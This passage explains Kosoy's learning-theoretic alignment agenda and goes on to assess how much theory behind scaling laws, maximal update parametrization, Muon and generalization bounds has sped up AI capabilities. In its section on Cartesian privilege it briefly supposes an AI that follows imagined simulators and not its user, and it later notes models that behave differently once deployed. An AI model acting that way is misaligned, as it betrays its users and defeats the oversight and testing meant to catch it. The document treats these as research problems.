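Kosoy became interested in the mathematics of AGI after finding work by Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the mathematics later persuaded her that the danger was real. Her learning-theoretic agenda has the same goal as agent foundations but uses the tools of learning theory. She hopes to define an aligned agent exactly and then find an algorithm that meets the definition, either provably or at least according to a well-supported conjecture, as cryptographers do with codes. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take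 on AGI safety* calls this a "desiderata-first approach", in contrast to starting with a likely algorithm and working out how to make it safe.

Soares argued that adding researchers to an alignment programme doesn't help much. Kosoy disagrees about her own programme, which has many well-specified problems that people could work on at the same time. If she is right, money could speed it up considerably. But Soares made an exception for agent foundations partly because he thought its progress was so serial, and that reason applies less to her work the more of it can be done in parallel.

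Many of the problems on her list concern guarantees that learning theorists usually want and AIXI doesn't provide. They want a learner that eventually does well in whichever world it is in. AIXI does well on average over the worlds in its prior, but it may still do badly in the actual one.

**Traps.** A trap is a situation that the agent can't get out of. Suppose there are two possible worlds. In the first, choosing A on the first step gives a reward of 1 on every step afterwards, and choosing B gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. If the agent chooses A with probability p, its expected regret over T steps is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T, so whatever p is, the regret is at least T/2 in one of the worlds. Flipping a coin gives exactly T/2 in both.

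The coin flip loses an expected 0.5 per step over 10,000 steps. Regret matching, with two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, would lose at most 0.014 per step over the same period, and that loss would keep shrinking. In the trap, the expected loss stays at 0.5 per step however long the agent runs, because the agent learns which world it is in only when it can no longer use the knowledge.

A Bayesian agent that gives the first world a 90 per cent chance chooses A. This is the best choice given its beliefs, but if they are wrong, it loses everything. An agent can also believe in a trap that doesn't exist. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that, with an unlucky choice of the computer used to define simplicity, AIXI can start out nearly certain that departing from some dull routine will bring zero reward for ever. As long as the routine yields some reward, AIXI never tries anything else,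 so it never discovers the mistake.

Reinforcement learning theorists often assume that every action is reversible. Kosoy thinks this is obviously false, since people can jump off cliffs, and the assumption isn't enough to give her the guarantee she wants. She would like regret to depend mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the world. A terminal that gives a reward only when the agent enters a 20-bit password adds only those 20 bits to the description, but the agent has to guess among about a million passwords. This happens even though the agent can always try again, so there is no trap. One of Kosoy's ideas for dealing with traps, where an action can't be undone, is to start from actions that people already know are safe and use them to find out which others are.

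A problem is nonrealizable when the true world isn't among the agent's hypotheses. Real agents normally face such problems because, like Emmy in *Embedded Agency*, they are smaller than their world. Even AIXI faces one if its world contains another AIXI, because each of its hypotheses is a program and no program can compute AIXI.

**Value ontology.** AIXI's utility depends only on what it observes, but people care about things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria. One could score each stream of observations by the expected number of malaria cases given those observations, but that number is an average over many possible worlds, so a guarantee about it may not hold in the actual one. Different agents also observe different things, so it is hard even to define what it means for an AI and its user to want the same outcome. The problem closely resembles ontology identification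 in MIRI's 2014 agenda.

**Cartesian privilege.** AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the program needed to compute the agent's observations from its actions, but physicists call a theory simple if its basic equations are. The same equations would be far more complicated if they were rewritten as rules for the colours at each point on someone's retina. An agent with AIXI's prior may therefore find it simpler to believe that it has a special place in the universe, for instance because someone is simulating it in particular. Kosoy treats this as a safety problem, because an AI that believed in such simulators might do what they seemed to want instead of what its user wants.

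Kosoy also wants a way to tell from a system's behaviour whether it is an agent and what its goal is. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, described earlier, seems to rule this out, since one can always invent a goal that rewards exactly what the system did. Kosoy responds by counting the bits needed to state a goal. A goal that merely lists the behaviour takes about as many bits as the behaviour, so it explains nothing, while a real goal is short and accounts for much of the behaviour. This approach is promising but unfinished. She conjectured that a perfect agent's behaviour would nearly determine its goal, but the conjecture was false as she first stated it.

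### What infra-Bayesianism changes

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, is her main answer to nonrealizability. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen, but an infra-Bayesian one can leave some probabilities unspecified by allowing a set of probability distributions. The agent judges each policy by how well it would do under the worst distribution in the set, which Kosoy describes as a game against an opponent called Murphy.

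Suppose an agent can bet on each symbol in a sequence, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong, or can decline to bet. The even-numbered symbols are all 0s, and the odd-numbered ones come from a source far more complicated than the agent. The agent can't model the whole sequence, but it can learn the incomplete hypothesis that even-numbered symbols are 0s and the rest could be anything. Against Murphy, it can't expect to win a bet on an odd-numbered symbol, so it bets only on the even-numbered ones. Over 1,000 symbols it earns 500, whatever the source does.

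Solomonoff's method sometimes works without the new framework. Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that a version of it learns to predict the regular symbols in a sequence like this one, even if no program could produce the whole sequence. But their result is about prediction, and the corresponding guarantee for an agent that acts is one of the open problems Kosoy lists.

Infra-Bayesian regret compares the reward an agent is guaranteed with the most it could have guaranteed if it had known the right hypothesis from the start. An agent that plans against Murphy is also planning for a zero-sum game, and two infra-Bayesian agents playing such a game will reach a Nash equilibrium under suitable conditions. Newcomb's problem also fits the framework. The agent can't simulate the predictor, because the predictor simulates the agent, but it can still hold the incomplete hypothesis that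 the prediction will match its choice. It is less clear that agents should always plan for the worst case. Kosoy has a conjecture that would justify doing so from basic principles, and a proof would remove much of the doubt.

The recent results are mostly bounds on how fast such agents can learn. Kosoy's master's thesis dealt with a simple case, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose payoffs it knows only imprecisely. In April 2025 she and Appel published a much more general theory. It settles which problems of this kind an agent can learn at a power-law rate and improves on the best known regret bounds in two test cases. They didn't ask whether an efficient algorithm could achieve those bounds.

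In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, which Kosoy announced in June 2025, the learner may give several answers at once. A prediction counts as correct if one of the answers is right and the true hypothesis allows all of them. She proved that the number of mistakes a learner must make over N rounds is always either a fixed number, about √N, or about N, ignoring logarithmic factors.

Kosoy's *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) presents prediction algorithms that are fast, need little memory and make few mistakes on highly repetitive sequences. One bound on the number of mistakes depends on the length of the shortest recipe that builds the sequence by joining pieces together. For example, the recipe "write 01, then double what you have 20 times" gives more than two million symbols. Solomonoff's predictor also makes few mistakes on such a sequence, but nobody can run it. Kosoy gets a practical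 method by considering far fewer kinds of pattern.

None of this work has yet aligned a system, and Kosoy's proposal for doing so is still informal. Under this proposal, the AI would work out which computations the universe is running and which of those are agents. It would identify its user as the agent in a tight causal loop with it, then infer the user's goals and pursue them. Almost every step depends on unfinished theory.

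### What Kosoy holds back

The 2026 paper on sequences is a step towards what Kosoy calls a frugal universal prior. This would be a set of weighted hypotheses rich enough to describe the real world, but structured so that an efficient algorithm could learn with it. Anyone trying to build a very capable AI would also want such a prior.

Deep learning theory is one way to look for such a prior, since transformers may already use one. Kosoy doesn't prioritize it, partly because academics already study it and partly because breakthroughs "might have major capability implications". She adds that the same concern might apply to other parts of her agenda. She thinks alignment researchers can still reasonably work on deep learning theory if they are especially well placed to and have the discipline to "self-censor if necessary".

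Kosoy was similarly careful in the interview. Petillo suggested that developers might eventually add something like reinforcement learning to language models, to get the kind of creativity that AlphaZero showed at Go. She broadly agreed, but declined to speculate further about how to make AI more powerful, because "it's not good information to have out there". Just over a year later, DeepSeek released R1, which relied heavily on reinforcement learning. Her silence didn't delay the idea, because many people already had it, but silence could matter more for results that only her own group is close to finding.

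Kosoy's caution is selective, and much lighter than MIRI's 2018 policy. She publishes papers and recorded lectures, and says that a shortage of competent researchers is what limits progress. Publishing is reasonable if her agenda is mostly harmless until late, but if the agenda succeeded, it would also make AI more capable. Kosoy doesn't think it is enough for an AI to cause no harm, since a program that does nothing also causes none. She wants aligned systems powerful enough to defend people against dangerous ones, and one way she imagines building them is with a new kind of AI algorithm that would replace deep learning. If an efficient learning algorithm were ready before the theory of goals, others could give it any goal they liked.

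The rule doesn't help us judge the agenda as a whole, because Kosoy uses learning theory to explain what an agent is. The rule works better when applied to her problems one at a time. An efficient way to learn from a rich prior would help anyone who builds AI. Explaining how an agent can value things it never observes, or how it can tell which agent is its user, would mainly help someone who wants to align an agent. Kosoy's wariness about deep learning theory is roughly consistent with the rule.

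Even so, some of the problems are hard to sort. To trust an AI to learn its user's values, Kosoy needs to know how much data the AI will need, and a theorem that establishes this would probably also show how fast the AI can learn other things. Google's researchers studied embeddedness, which looks like a question purely about agency, to give AI agents better social abilities.

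## Scaling laws, learning-rate transfer and the Muon optimizer

The rule's warning about learning should be easiest to confirm in the theory of deep learning, which Kosoy is wary of advancing. Most recent AI systems are neural networks, and anything that makes training them cheaper is worth a lot of money. Three results have clearly helped developers. They use scaling laws to decide how large a network to train on a given budget. Maximal update parametrization lets them choose the settings for a large network by experimenting on a small one. Muon is a training algorithm. It is less clear how much theory contributed to these results, because developers also rely on measurements and on methods found by trial and error.

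### How loss falls with size

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained networks with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss fell in a very regular way. With plenty of data, it followed

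L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by 0.84, whatever N was to begin with. Similar power laws held for the amount of data and computing, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. The exact shape of the network hardly mattered.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the exponent 0.076 to their results rather than deriving it from theory. They compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules. They hoped someone would find a theory that explained the formulas, as statistical mechanics explains thermodynamics.

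That theory is still incomplete. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes small networks that learned to predict random walks on a random graph. Their loss followed power laws even though neither the graph nor the walks contained any. This counts against the idea that the curves must come from power laws in language, such as a few words making up much of any text. According to the paper, one formula people use to find the best network size also lacks theoretical support and often fits significantly worse than the alternatives.

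### The 2022 correction

A developer usually knows the compute budget before choosing the size of the network. Training takes about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token needs roughly two operations per parameter to run the network and four more to work out how to adjust it. On a fixed budget, a larger network therefore has to learn from fewer tokens.

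Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing to make the model larger. For ten times the computing, they suggested 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Other developers did much the same. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters, many more than GPT-3, but both were trained on about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training over 400 models. They fitted the formula

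L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is from its limited training. For a fixed amount of computing C = 6ND, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D to C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both grow like the square root of C, so 100 times the computing calls for 10 times the parameters and 10 times the tokens. The fit gave an exponent of 0.46 for N. Two methods that don't rely on this formula gave 0.50 and 0.49.

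For the same hundredfold increase, the earlier advice would give about 30 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens. Suppose that α and β are both 0.3 and that the second and third terms both start at 0.2. Growing parameters and tokens equally halves each term, so the total is 0.20 above E. Under the earlier advice, the terms fall to 0.07 and 0.14, for a total of 0.21. Equal growth would reach 0.21 with about 30 per cent less computing, and the saving grows with the budget.

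Hoffmann and colleagues tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about as much computing as Gopher's training had. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks and scored more than 7 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It also took much less computing to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

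Kaplan and colleagues went wrong mainly in how they set up their experiments. Developers normally reduce the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, during training. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every model. Their results for small amounts of data therefore came from the middle of long runs, before the learning rate had fallen, and looked worse than those from properly planned short runs would have. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites later studies that attribute the error partly to the small size of the models and the decision not to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

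The correction has held up fairly well. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, notes that other groups also found roughly equal growth, although the best ratio depends on data quality. The rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), developers now often deliberately go far beyond it, because a small model with extra training is cheaper to run. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, say that frontier models exceed it by up to 100 times.

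Theory contributed the three-part formula, which comes from a standard way of breaking down error in statistics, and a little calculus turns it into advice. Classical generalization bounds played no part in the fit. Everything that made the advice useful, including the finding that α and β are nearly equal, came from training hundreds of models and recording the results.

### Why the best learning rate depends on width

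Theory contributed much more to maximal update parametrization. This method deals with hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. If the rate is too low, the network learns slowly, and if it is too high, training breaks down. Developers can't afford to train a huge network many times to find the best rate, so they would like to find it on a small one. Under standard settings, however, the best rate changes with width, the number of units in a layer. In one experiment in *Tensor Programs V* (2022), the best rate shifted about tenfold as the width of a simple image classifier grew from 256 to 8,192.

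The reason is that a unit's initial sum and the changes made by training grow at different rates as the network gets wider. A unit in a hidden layer adds up its n inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The weights start out random, so the contributions partly cancel out, and n contributions of size 1 typically add up to about √n. Training moves the weights in directions that align with the inputs, so the resulting changes mostly add together and their total grows in proportion to n. When the width increases from 256 to 4,096, the random sum grows by a factor of 4 and the total of the changes by a factor of 16.

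Standard settings make the initial weights smaller in wider networks to allow for the random sum, but they don't adjust the weight changes made during training. Adam, a common training algorithm, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient (the direction and steepness of the change in loss). A learning rate that suits a width of 256 is therefore 16 times too high for the hidden layers at a width of 4,096, so maximal update parametrization divides it by 16.

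Lowering the rate for every layer would cause a different problem. The network represents each token by a list of numbers, called an embedding, and each number changes by about the same amount per step at any width. With a lower rate, a wide network would hardly learn its embeddings. The parametrization therefore has a separate rule for each kind of layer, which keeps every layer learning at a useful speed as the network gets wider. The rules come from earlier papers in the *Tensor Programs* series, which studied networks in the limit of infinite width. Theorists worked out this mathematics before anyone had a practical use for it.

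The researchers tuned a model with 40 million parameters and copied its settings to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. They report that the search took only 7 per cent as much compute as training the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for one they trained with GPT-3's original settings, and it did about as well as the published 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 across their set of tests.

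That comparison isn't well controlled, as the researchers admit. The model with the original settings mistakenly used a different version of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another. The new model also ran at higher numerical precision, because training kept breaking down otherwise. A smaller test on translation is more convincing because both methods had the same computing budget. Tuning a quarter-width model and copying its settings gave a median score of 35.33, while tuning the full model directly gave 35.00. When the researchers copied settings without the parametrization, training failed completely. The method clearly works in this test, but it improves quality only slightly.

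The theory justifies copying settings across widths only. For depth, batch size and length of training, the evidence is experimental, and settings that control memorization generally don't transfer. The theory also doesn't explain why a small network's best learning rate is already close to the large network's, even though the small network performs much worse. The method is useful only because of this difference, since nobody would need the large network if the small one performed as well. *Tensor Programs V* leaves the explanation to future work.

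Developers can also get a similar benefit more crudely by finding the best learning rate at several small model sizes and fitting a curve, as Gundlach et al. and Patel and Han did in their experiments. This takes more trial runs, and a single rate for the whole network may still leave some layers learning too slowly. Without the theory, developers would probably have spent more on tuning and got slightly worse models, but it is hard to identify a capability they would have missed.

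### Muon

For nearly a decade, most developers trained networks with AdamW, a version of Adam that sets a separate step size for each parameter. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the weights between two layers as a matrix. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, called the momentum, which is also a matrix.

A matrix's singular values are the amounts by which it stretches its inputs in different perpendicular directions. Suppose the momentum matrix has singular values of 10 and 0.1. A step proportional to the momentum would change the layer 100 times as much in one direction as in the other. Muon replaces the momentum M = UΣVᵀ with the nearest orthogonal matrix, UVᵀ, which has the same directions but singular values of 1 and 1. Both directions then get a step of the same size, including the one in which the accumulated gradient was small.

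Finding that matrix exactly would take too long at every step, so Muon uses an approximation. The version in *Muon* (2025) applies the polynomial

3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

to the singular values five times, using only matrix multiplication. If the algorithm first scales 10 and 0.1 down to 1 and 0.01, both come out at about 0.70. They are not 1, but they are equal, and developers can adjust the overall size of the step afterwards.

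*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) describes Muon as a close theoretical relative of Shampoo, an older optimizer, and reports that the scaling rules of maximal update parametrization work with Muon. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) says that researchers still don't understand well when or why Muon beats AdamW. It adds that Muon is typically faster only early in training, and its experiments suggest switching to AdamW later.

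Estimates of Muon's advantage over AdamW vary a lot. In the original NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, Muon was 1.3 times as fast. Researchers at Moonshot, the company behind the Kimi models, later reported that it was about twice as efficient. The paper *Muon* supports the larger figure. In its test, Muon needed 48–52 per cent of AdamW's computing to reach the same loss.

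Other tests found a much smaller advantage for Muon. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers and argues that earlier researchers often gave AdamW a learning rate that was too low. One of Moonshot's comparisons was also made before the learning rate had finished falling, which may have favoured Muon significantly. The sequel, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), puts Muon's advantage at about 10 per cent for models with 1.2 billion parameters. A modified version of Muon had an advantage of 20–30 per cent, which grew in longer runs.

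Whether Muon is the better optimizer also depends on whether the goal is to save data or training time. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired comparisons that used equal data. But AdamW was ahead on language models when the two were compared by training time, because Muon's own calculations took up over half of its time. Those models were small and the code was a reference version, so Muon may lose less time in other settings. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) found Muon at most 1.2 times slower when both optimizers ran under the same conditions.

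Developers have adopted it anyway, especially in China. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says DeepSeek used Muon for most of the model because the model learned faster and more stably with it, and kept AdamW for a few parts such as the embeddings. DeepSeek later split some of the matrices into smaller blocks and applied Muon to each block separately. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that this worked better, and that the developers of GLM-5 and Kimi K3 found the same. All these developers could have trained similar models with AdamW at a somewhat higher cost.

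### How much came from theory

One estimate is that, across AI as a whole, better algorithms reduced the computing needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues later trained small models with and without particular innovations, extrapolated the results to 2023 computing budgets, and could account for a factor of 3,360.

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Equivalent growth in computing |
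|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs, an older kind of network, to Transformers | 352 times | 4.2 years |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' correction | 3.7 times | 11 months |
| Smaller changes | 2.6 times | 8 months |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes computing budgets for notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, a figure Gundlach and colleagues cite. At that rate, a twofold saving from Muon would be equal to about six months of budget growth, and a 10 per cent saving to about three and a half weeks.

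Gundlach and colleagues sort progress by innovation, and I know of no study that divides it between theory and trial and error. Still, judging from their figures, theory's direct share was probably small. Because the gains multiply, I compare their logarithms. On that measure, the move to Transformers, which came mostly from trial and error, accounts for 72 per cent of the total, and the correction accounts for 16 per cent. Crediting the whole correction to theory would still give theory a minor share, and most of the work behind the correction was measurement.

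These figures are uncertain because the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the conclusions depend on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. The Transformer result is especially sensitive to this extrapolation because the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. In the experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach one level of loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one.

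Patel and Han instead took a published training recipe and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. Better data improved efficiency by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7 (the match with the figure in the table is a coincidence). People improve data largely by filtering it, training a model and seeing whether the model gets better, so this result also points towards trial and error. But Patel and Han think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which small experiments can't show. They also suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models.

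The overall pace is even less certain. Epoch AI found estimates from 1.1 to 300 times a year, and the author's guess is 10 times, with an 80 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also got a very wide range when it estimated progress directly from individual models. Agreement between estimates can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates that costs halve every six to eight months, and argues that they describe different things, because two concern training and the third concerns running a finished model.

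The rule is therefore right that work on learning has made AI more capable, but theory contributed less than the rule implies. This fits Millidge's view that advanced mathematics has contributed little to capabilities progress. Maximal update parametrization is the best counterexample, since its theory came first and specified what engineers should change, but it mainly saved them money on tuning.

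I also doubt that these results brought powerful AI much closer. The 2022 correction would have had the 11-month effect shown in the table only if computing were all that mattered and nobody else would otherwise have noticed the mistake. I think another laboratory would probably have noticed, because the experiments were well within a large company's means and each new model gave companies a reason to look again. The mistake had also slowed developers down, because for two years the best-known result on how to scale language models encouraged them to waste part of their budgets.

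### What safety researchers gained

Scaling laws benefit safety mainly through forecasting. With a fitted scaling law, a developer can estimate a model's loss before paying for the training run, and outsiders can estimate how much a company's models would improve with a larger budget. Researchers have also applied scaling laws directly to an alignment problem, reward over-optimization, as described earlier.

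Measurements of algorithmic progress also matter for policy. Epoch AI points out that if the computing needed for a given capability falls quickly, novices may be able to train a model that helps them make biological weapons soon after the leading companies can train one. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the largest gains appear only at large scale, limits on computing would slow algorithmic progress too. A cap on computing would then be more effective than it looks, which would help those who want an international halt, such as MIRI. The cap might also restrain AI systems that do AI research, since they would need more computing to benefit fully from what they discovered. Gundlach and colleagues did this work to understand progress, and it seems at least as useful to governments as to AI companies.

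Predicting a model's behaviour is much harder than predicting its loss. Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in loss may hide sudden changes in what a model can do. A developer may know that the next model's loss will be 1.98 instead of 2.03 without knowing whether it will be able to write a computer virus, let alone whether it will release one.

Maximal update parametrization lets developers use a small model to choose the learning rate for a large one, but the two models still behave differently after training. A safety researcher therefore can't predict what the large model will do simply by looking at the small one. Muon helps safety researchers even less, beyond slightly reducing the compute that everyone's experiments need.

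A better theory might eventually help more. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) argues that one is emerging and proposes to call it "learning mechanics". The paper predicts that this theory will support mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks, in the way that physics supports biology. Interpretability could help people check a model's goals before they rely on it. But the theory is also meant to affect machine learning broadly, so the same advance would probably help developers train more capable models.

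## Generalization theory and singular learning theory

A central question in learning theory is why a network that fits its training examples should also do well on new ones. Under the rule, a good answer should mostly make AI more capable. But developers have used few of the many answers theorists have offered for neural networks. Meanwhile, one branch of the subject, singular learning theory, has become a research programme in alignment.

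### The classical bound

Suppose a learner picks one rule from a set H of possible rules, or hypotheses, after seeing m examples. The examples are independent and come from the same source as the cases the learner will meet later. The generalization gap is its error rate on new cases minus its error rate on the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m),

where |H| is the number of hypotheses.

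The proof starts with a single hypothesis chosen in advance. The examples work like an opinion poll, and the chance that they understate the hypothesis's error rate by more than ε is at most e^(−2mε²). But the learner chooses after seeing the examples, so it may pick a hypothesis whose error rate they understate. The chance that they understate the error rate of at least one of the |H| hypotheses by more than ε is at most |H|e^(−2mε²). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

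With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 2.2 percentage points, which is a useful guarantee. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000,000 possible settings, a number whose natural logarithm is about 11 billion. With a million examples, the bound on the gap is about 74. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is true but rules nothing out. Bringing it down to 0.1 would take about 550 billion independent examples.

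Other classical measures replace the number of hypotheses with a measure of how flexibly they can fit data. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of examples that the hypotheses can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity is how well the best hypothesis can fit random labels. Both rest on the idea that a good fit is stronger evidence that the learner will generalize when it couldn't have fitted any labels it was given.

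### Networks that memorize random labels

Counting parameters might exaggerate a network's freedom, if training only ever reached fairly simple functions. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They gave every training image a random label and trained standard networks without changing any settings. One network with 1.6 million parameters got these results:

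| Labels | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Random | 100% | 9.78% |

The random labels had no relation to the images, so the network had memorized 50,000 arbitrary answers. On new images it did no better than guessing. Training took only slightly longer than with the true labels. Networks could also fit the labels when the images were pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network matched 95.20 per cent of the random labels.

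Any bound that depends only on the network, the training algorithm and the number of examples must give the same figure for both rows of the table. That figure must be at least 90 points to cover the gap in the second row, so the bound can't explain why the gap in the first row is only 14. Bounds based on the VC dimension fail for this reason, as do bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much a learner's output can change if one example is replaced. Rademacher complexity fails more directly, because it measures the ability to fit random labels, which the experiment showed the network has.

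Regularization, meaning techniques that discourage memorization, doesn't explain the result either. Weight decay, which penalizes large parameters, raised accuracy on new images only from 85.75 to 86.03 per cent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) concludes that the learning algorithm generalizes well without a simple class of models to choose from. The explanation must therefore involve the data and which of the many perfect fits training finds.

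### What later bounds achieved

Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy found a more informative bound in 2017 using a method called PAC-Bayes. The bound depends on how far training moved the parameters from a starting guess and how precisely the trained parameters must be specified. For small networks that sorted handwritten digits into two groups, it guaranteed an error rate no higher than roughly 16 to 22 per cent, while the true rate was about 3 per cent.

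Others got similar results through compression. If a trained network compresses to k bits under a code fixed in advance, k ln 2 can replace ln|H| in the classical formula. A network that compresses to 100,000 bits after training on a million examples would have a gap of at most 0.19, however many parameters it has. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues later used compression to get meaningful bounds for language models.

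These bounds do distinguish real labels from random ones, because a network that has memorized noise doesn't compress well. But developers have little use for them, because they can test a finished network on 10,000 images it has never seen, using very little compute. That test involves only one hypothesis, so the classical formula puts the network's true error rate within 1.2 percentage points of the measured one.

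The bounds don't help much with safety either. They assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples, but alignment researchers worry most about systems that encounter unfamiliar cases or behave differently once they are in use.

Generalization theory has one fairly clear use in capabilities. In 2020 Pierre Foret and colleagues at Google introduced sharpness-aware minimization, a training method motivated by a PAC-Bayes bound. It looks for parameters whose loss stays low when they are changed slightly. The method made image classifiers more accurate but roughly doubled the computation needed for each training step, and there is no public evidence that leading language models depend on it.

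### Boosting and support vector machines

Learning theory had a better record before deep learning. In the late 1980s Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether a learner that does slightly better than guessing can always be made accurate. Robert Schapire proved in 1990 that it can, and he and Yoav Freund followed with a practical algorithm, AdaBoost, in 1995.

In each round AdaBoost gives more weight to the examples that earlier rules got wrong, finds a rule that beats chance on the reweighted examples, and adds it to a weighted vote. If every rule is right at least 60 per cent of the time, then after T rounds the vote is wrong on at most e^(−0.02T) of the training examples. After 461 rounds this bound is less than 1 in 10,000, so the vote makes no mistakes on a training set of 10,000.

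Support vector machines came out of Vladimir Vapnik's work on generalization in the early 1990s. They separate two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin on either side. Vapnik's theory supports this choice because one of its bounds depends on the width of the margin and not on the number of dimensions, which could be enormous.

In both cases the theory came first and engineers used it to decide what to build, so these methods support the rule's claim about learning. Developers used support vector machines widely until neural networks overtook them on images and language after 2012, and boosted decision trees are still a common choice for tables of data such as credit records. Some of this progress would have happened anyway, since Leo Breiman's random forests, which combine many decision trees in a simpler way, did a similar job by 2001. The effect on the arrival of AGI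 was probably small, since today's most capable systems descend from neural networks.

### The learning coefficient

Sumio Watanabe has spent more than two decades developing singular learning theory, which starts from the fact that many different parameter settings of a neural network can compute the same function. Classical statistics mostly assumes this does not happen.

For example, suppose a model is y = (a + b)x and the correct slope is 3. The data determine only the sum of a and b, so the best settings form the line a + b = 3. If the model is y = ax + b instead, the data determine both parameters, and the best setting is a single point.

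Within some limited region, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a small oval for the second model, with an area proportional to ε. For the first model, they form a strip along the line, with a width proportional to √ε. If ε becomes 100 times smaller, the oval's area shrinks by a factor of 100, but the strip's area shrinks only by a factor of 10. In general, the volume of this set of settings shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ is 1 for the oval and 1/2 for the strip.

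If the data fully determine a model's d parameters, λ is d/2. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that each direction the data leave undetermined lowers it. λ also depends on how the loss rises with the parameters. If the loss rises with the fourth power of a single parameter, λ is 1/4 rather than 1/2.

A solution with a low coefficient is simple but not necessarily short, so the theory differs from Solomonoff's preference for short programs. The mathematician Daniel Murfet makes this point in the podcast interview *31 - Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024). Some networks seem to contain backup parts that take over when other parts fail. These backups make a network's description longer, but they let more of its parameters vary without hurting performance. Murfet speculates that a similar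 bias might lead trained agents to favour robust plans, such as changing their surroundings so that their own mistakes do less harm.

### When the less accurate solution wins

A Bayesian learner with n examples weights each parameter setting by e^(−n × loss), multiplied by the weight it had at the start. Near a solution with loss L, settings whose loss is more than about 1/n higher contribute little, and the rest take up a volume of about n^(−λ). The total weight near that solution is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ). Taking the logarithm and changing the sign gives

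nL + λ log n,

and the learner favours the solution for which this is lowest. The first term rewards accuracy and the second simplicity. Accuracy always wins eventually, because n grows faster than log n, but it can take a while.

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.100 and a λ of 50, while another is slightly less accurate but much simpler, with a loss of 0.101 and a λ of 10.

| Examples | Score of the accurate solution | Score of the simple solution | Favoured |
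|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,576 | 10,215 | Simple |
| 527,000 | 53,359 | 53,359 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 100,691 | 101,138 | Accurate |

The preference switches near 530,000 examples, where n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss, or 40 / 0.001. The switch is abrupt. Because the scores are logarithms, another 10,000 examples take the odds from even to about 10,000 to 1 for the accurate solution. (The formula leaves out smaller terms, which could move the switching point.)

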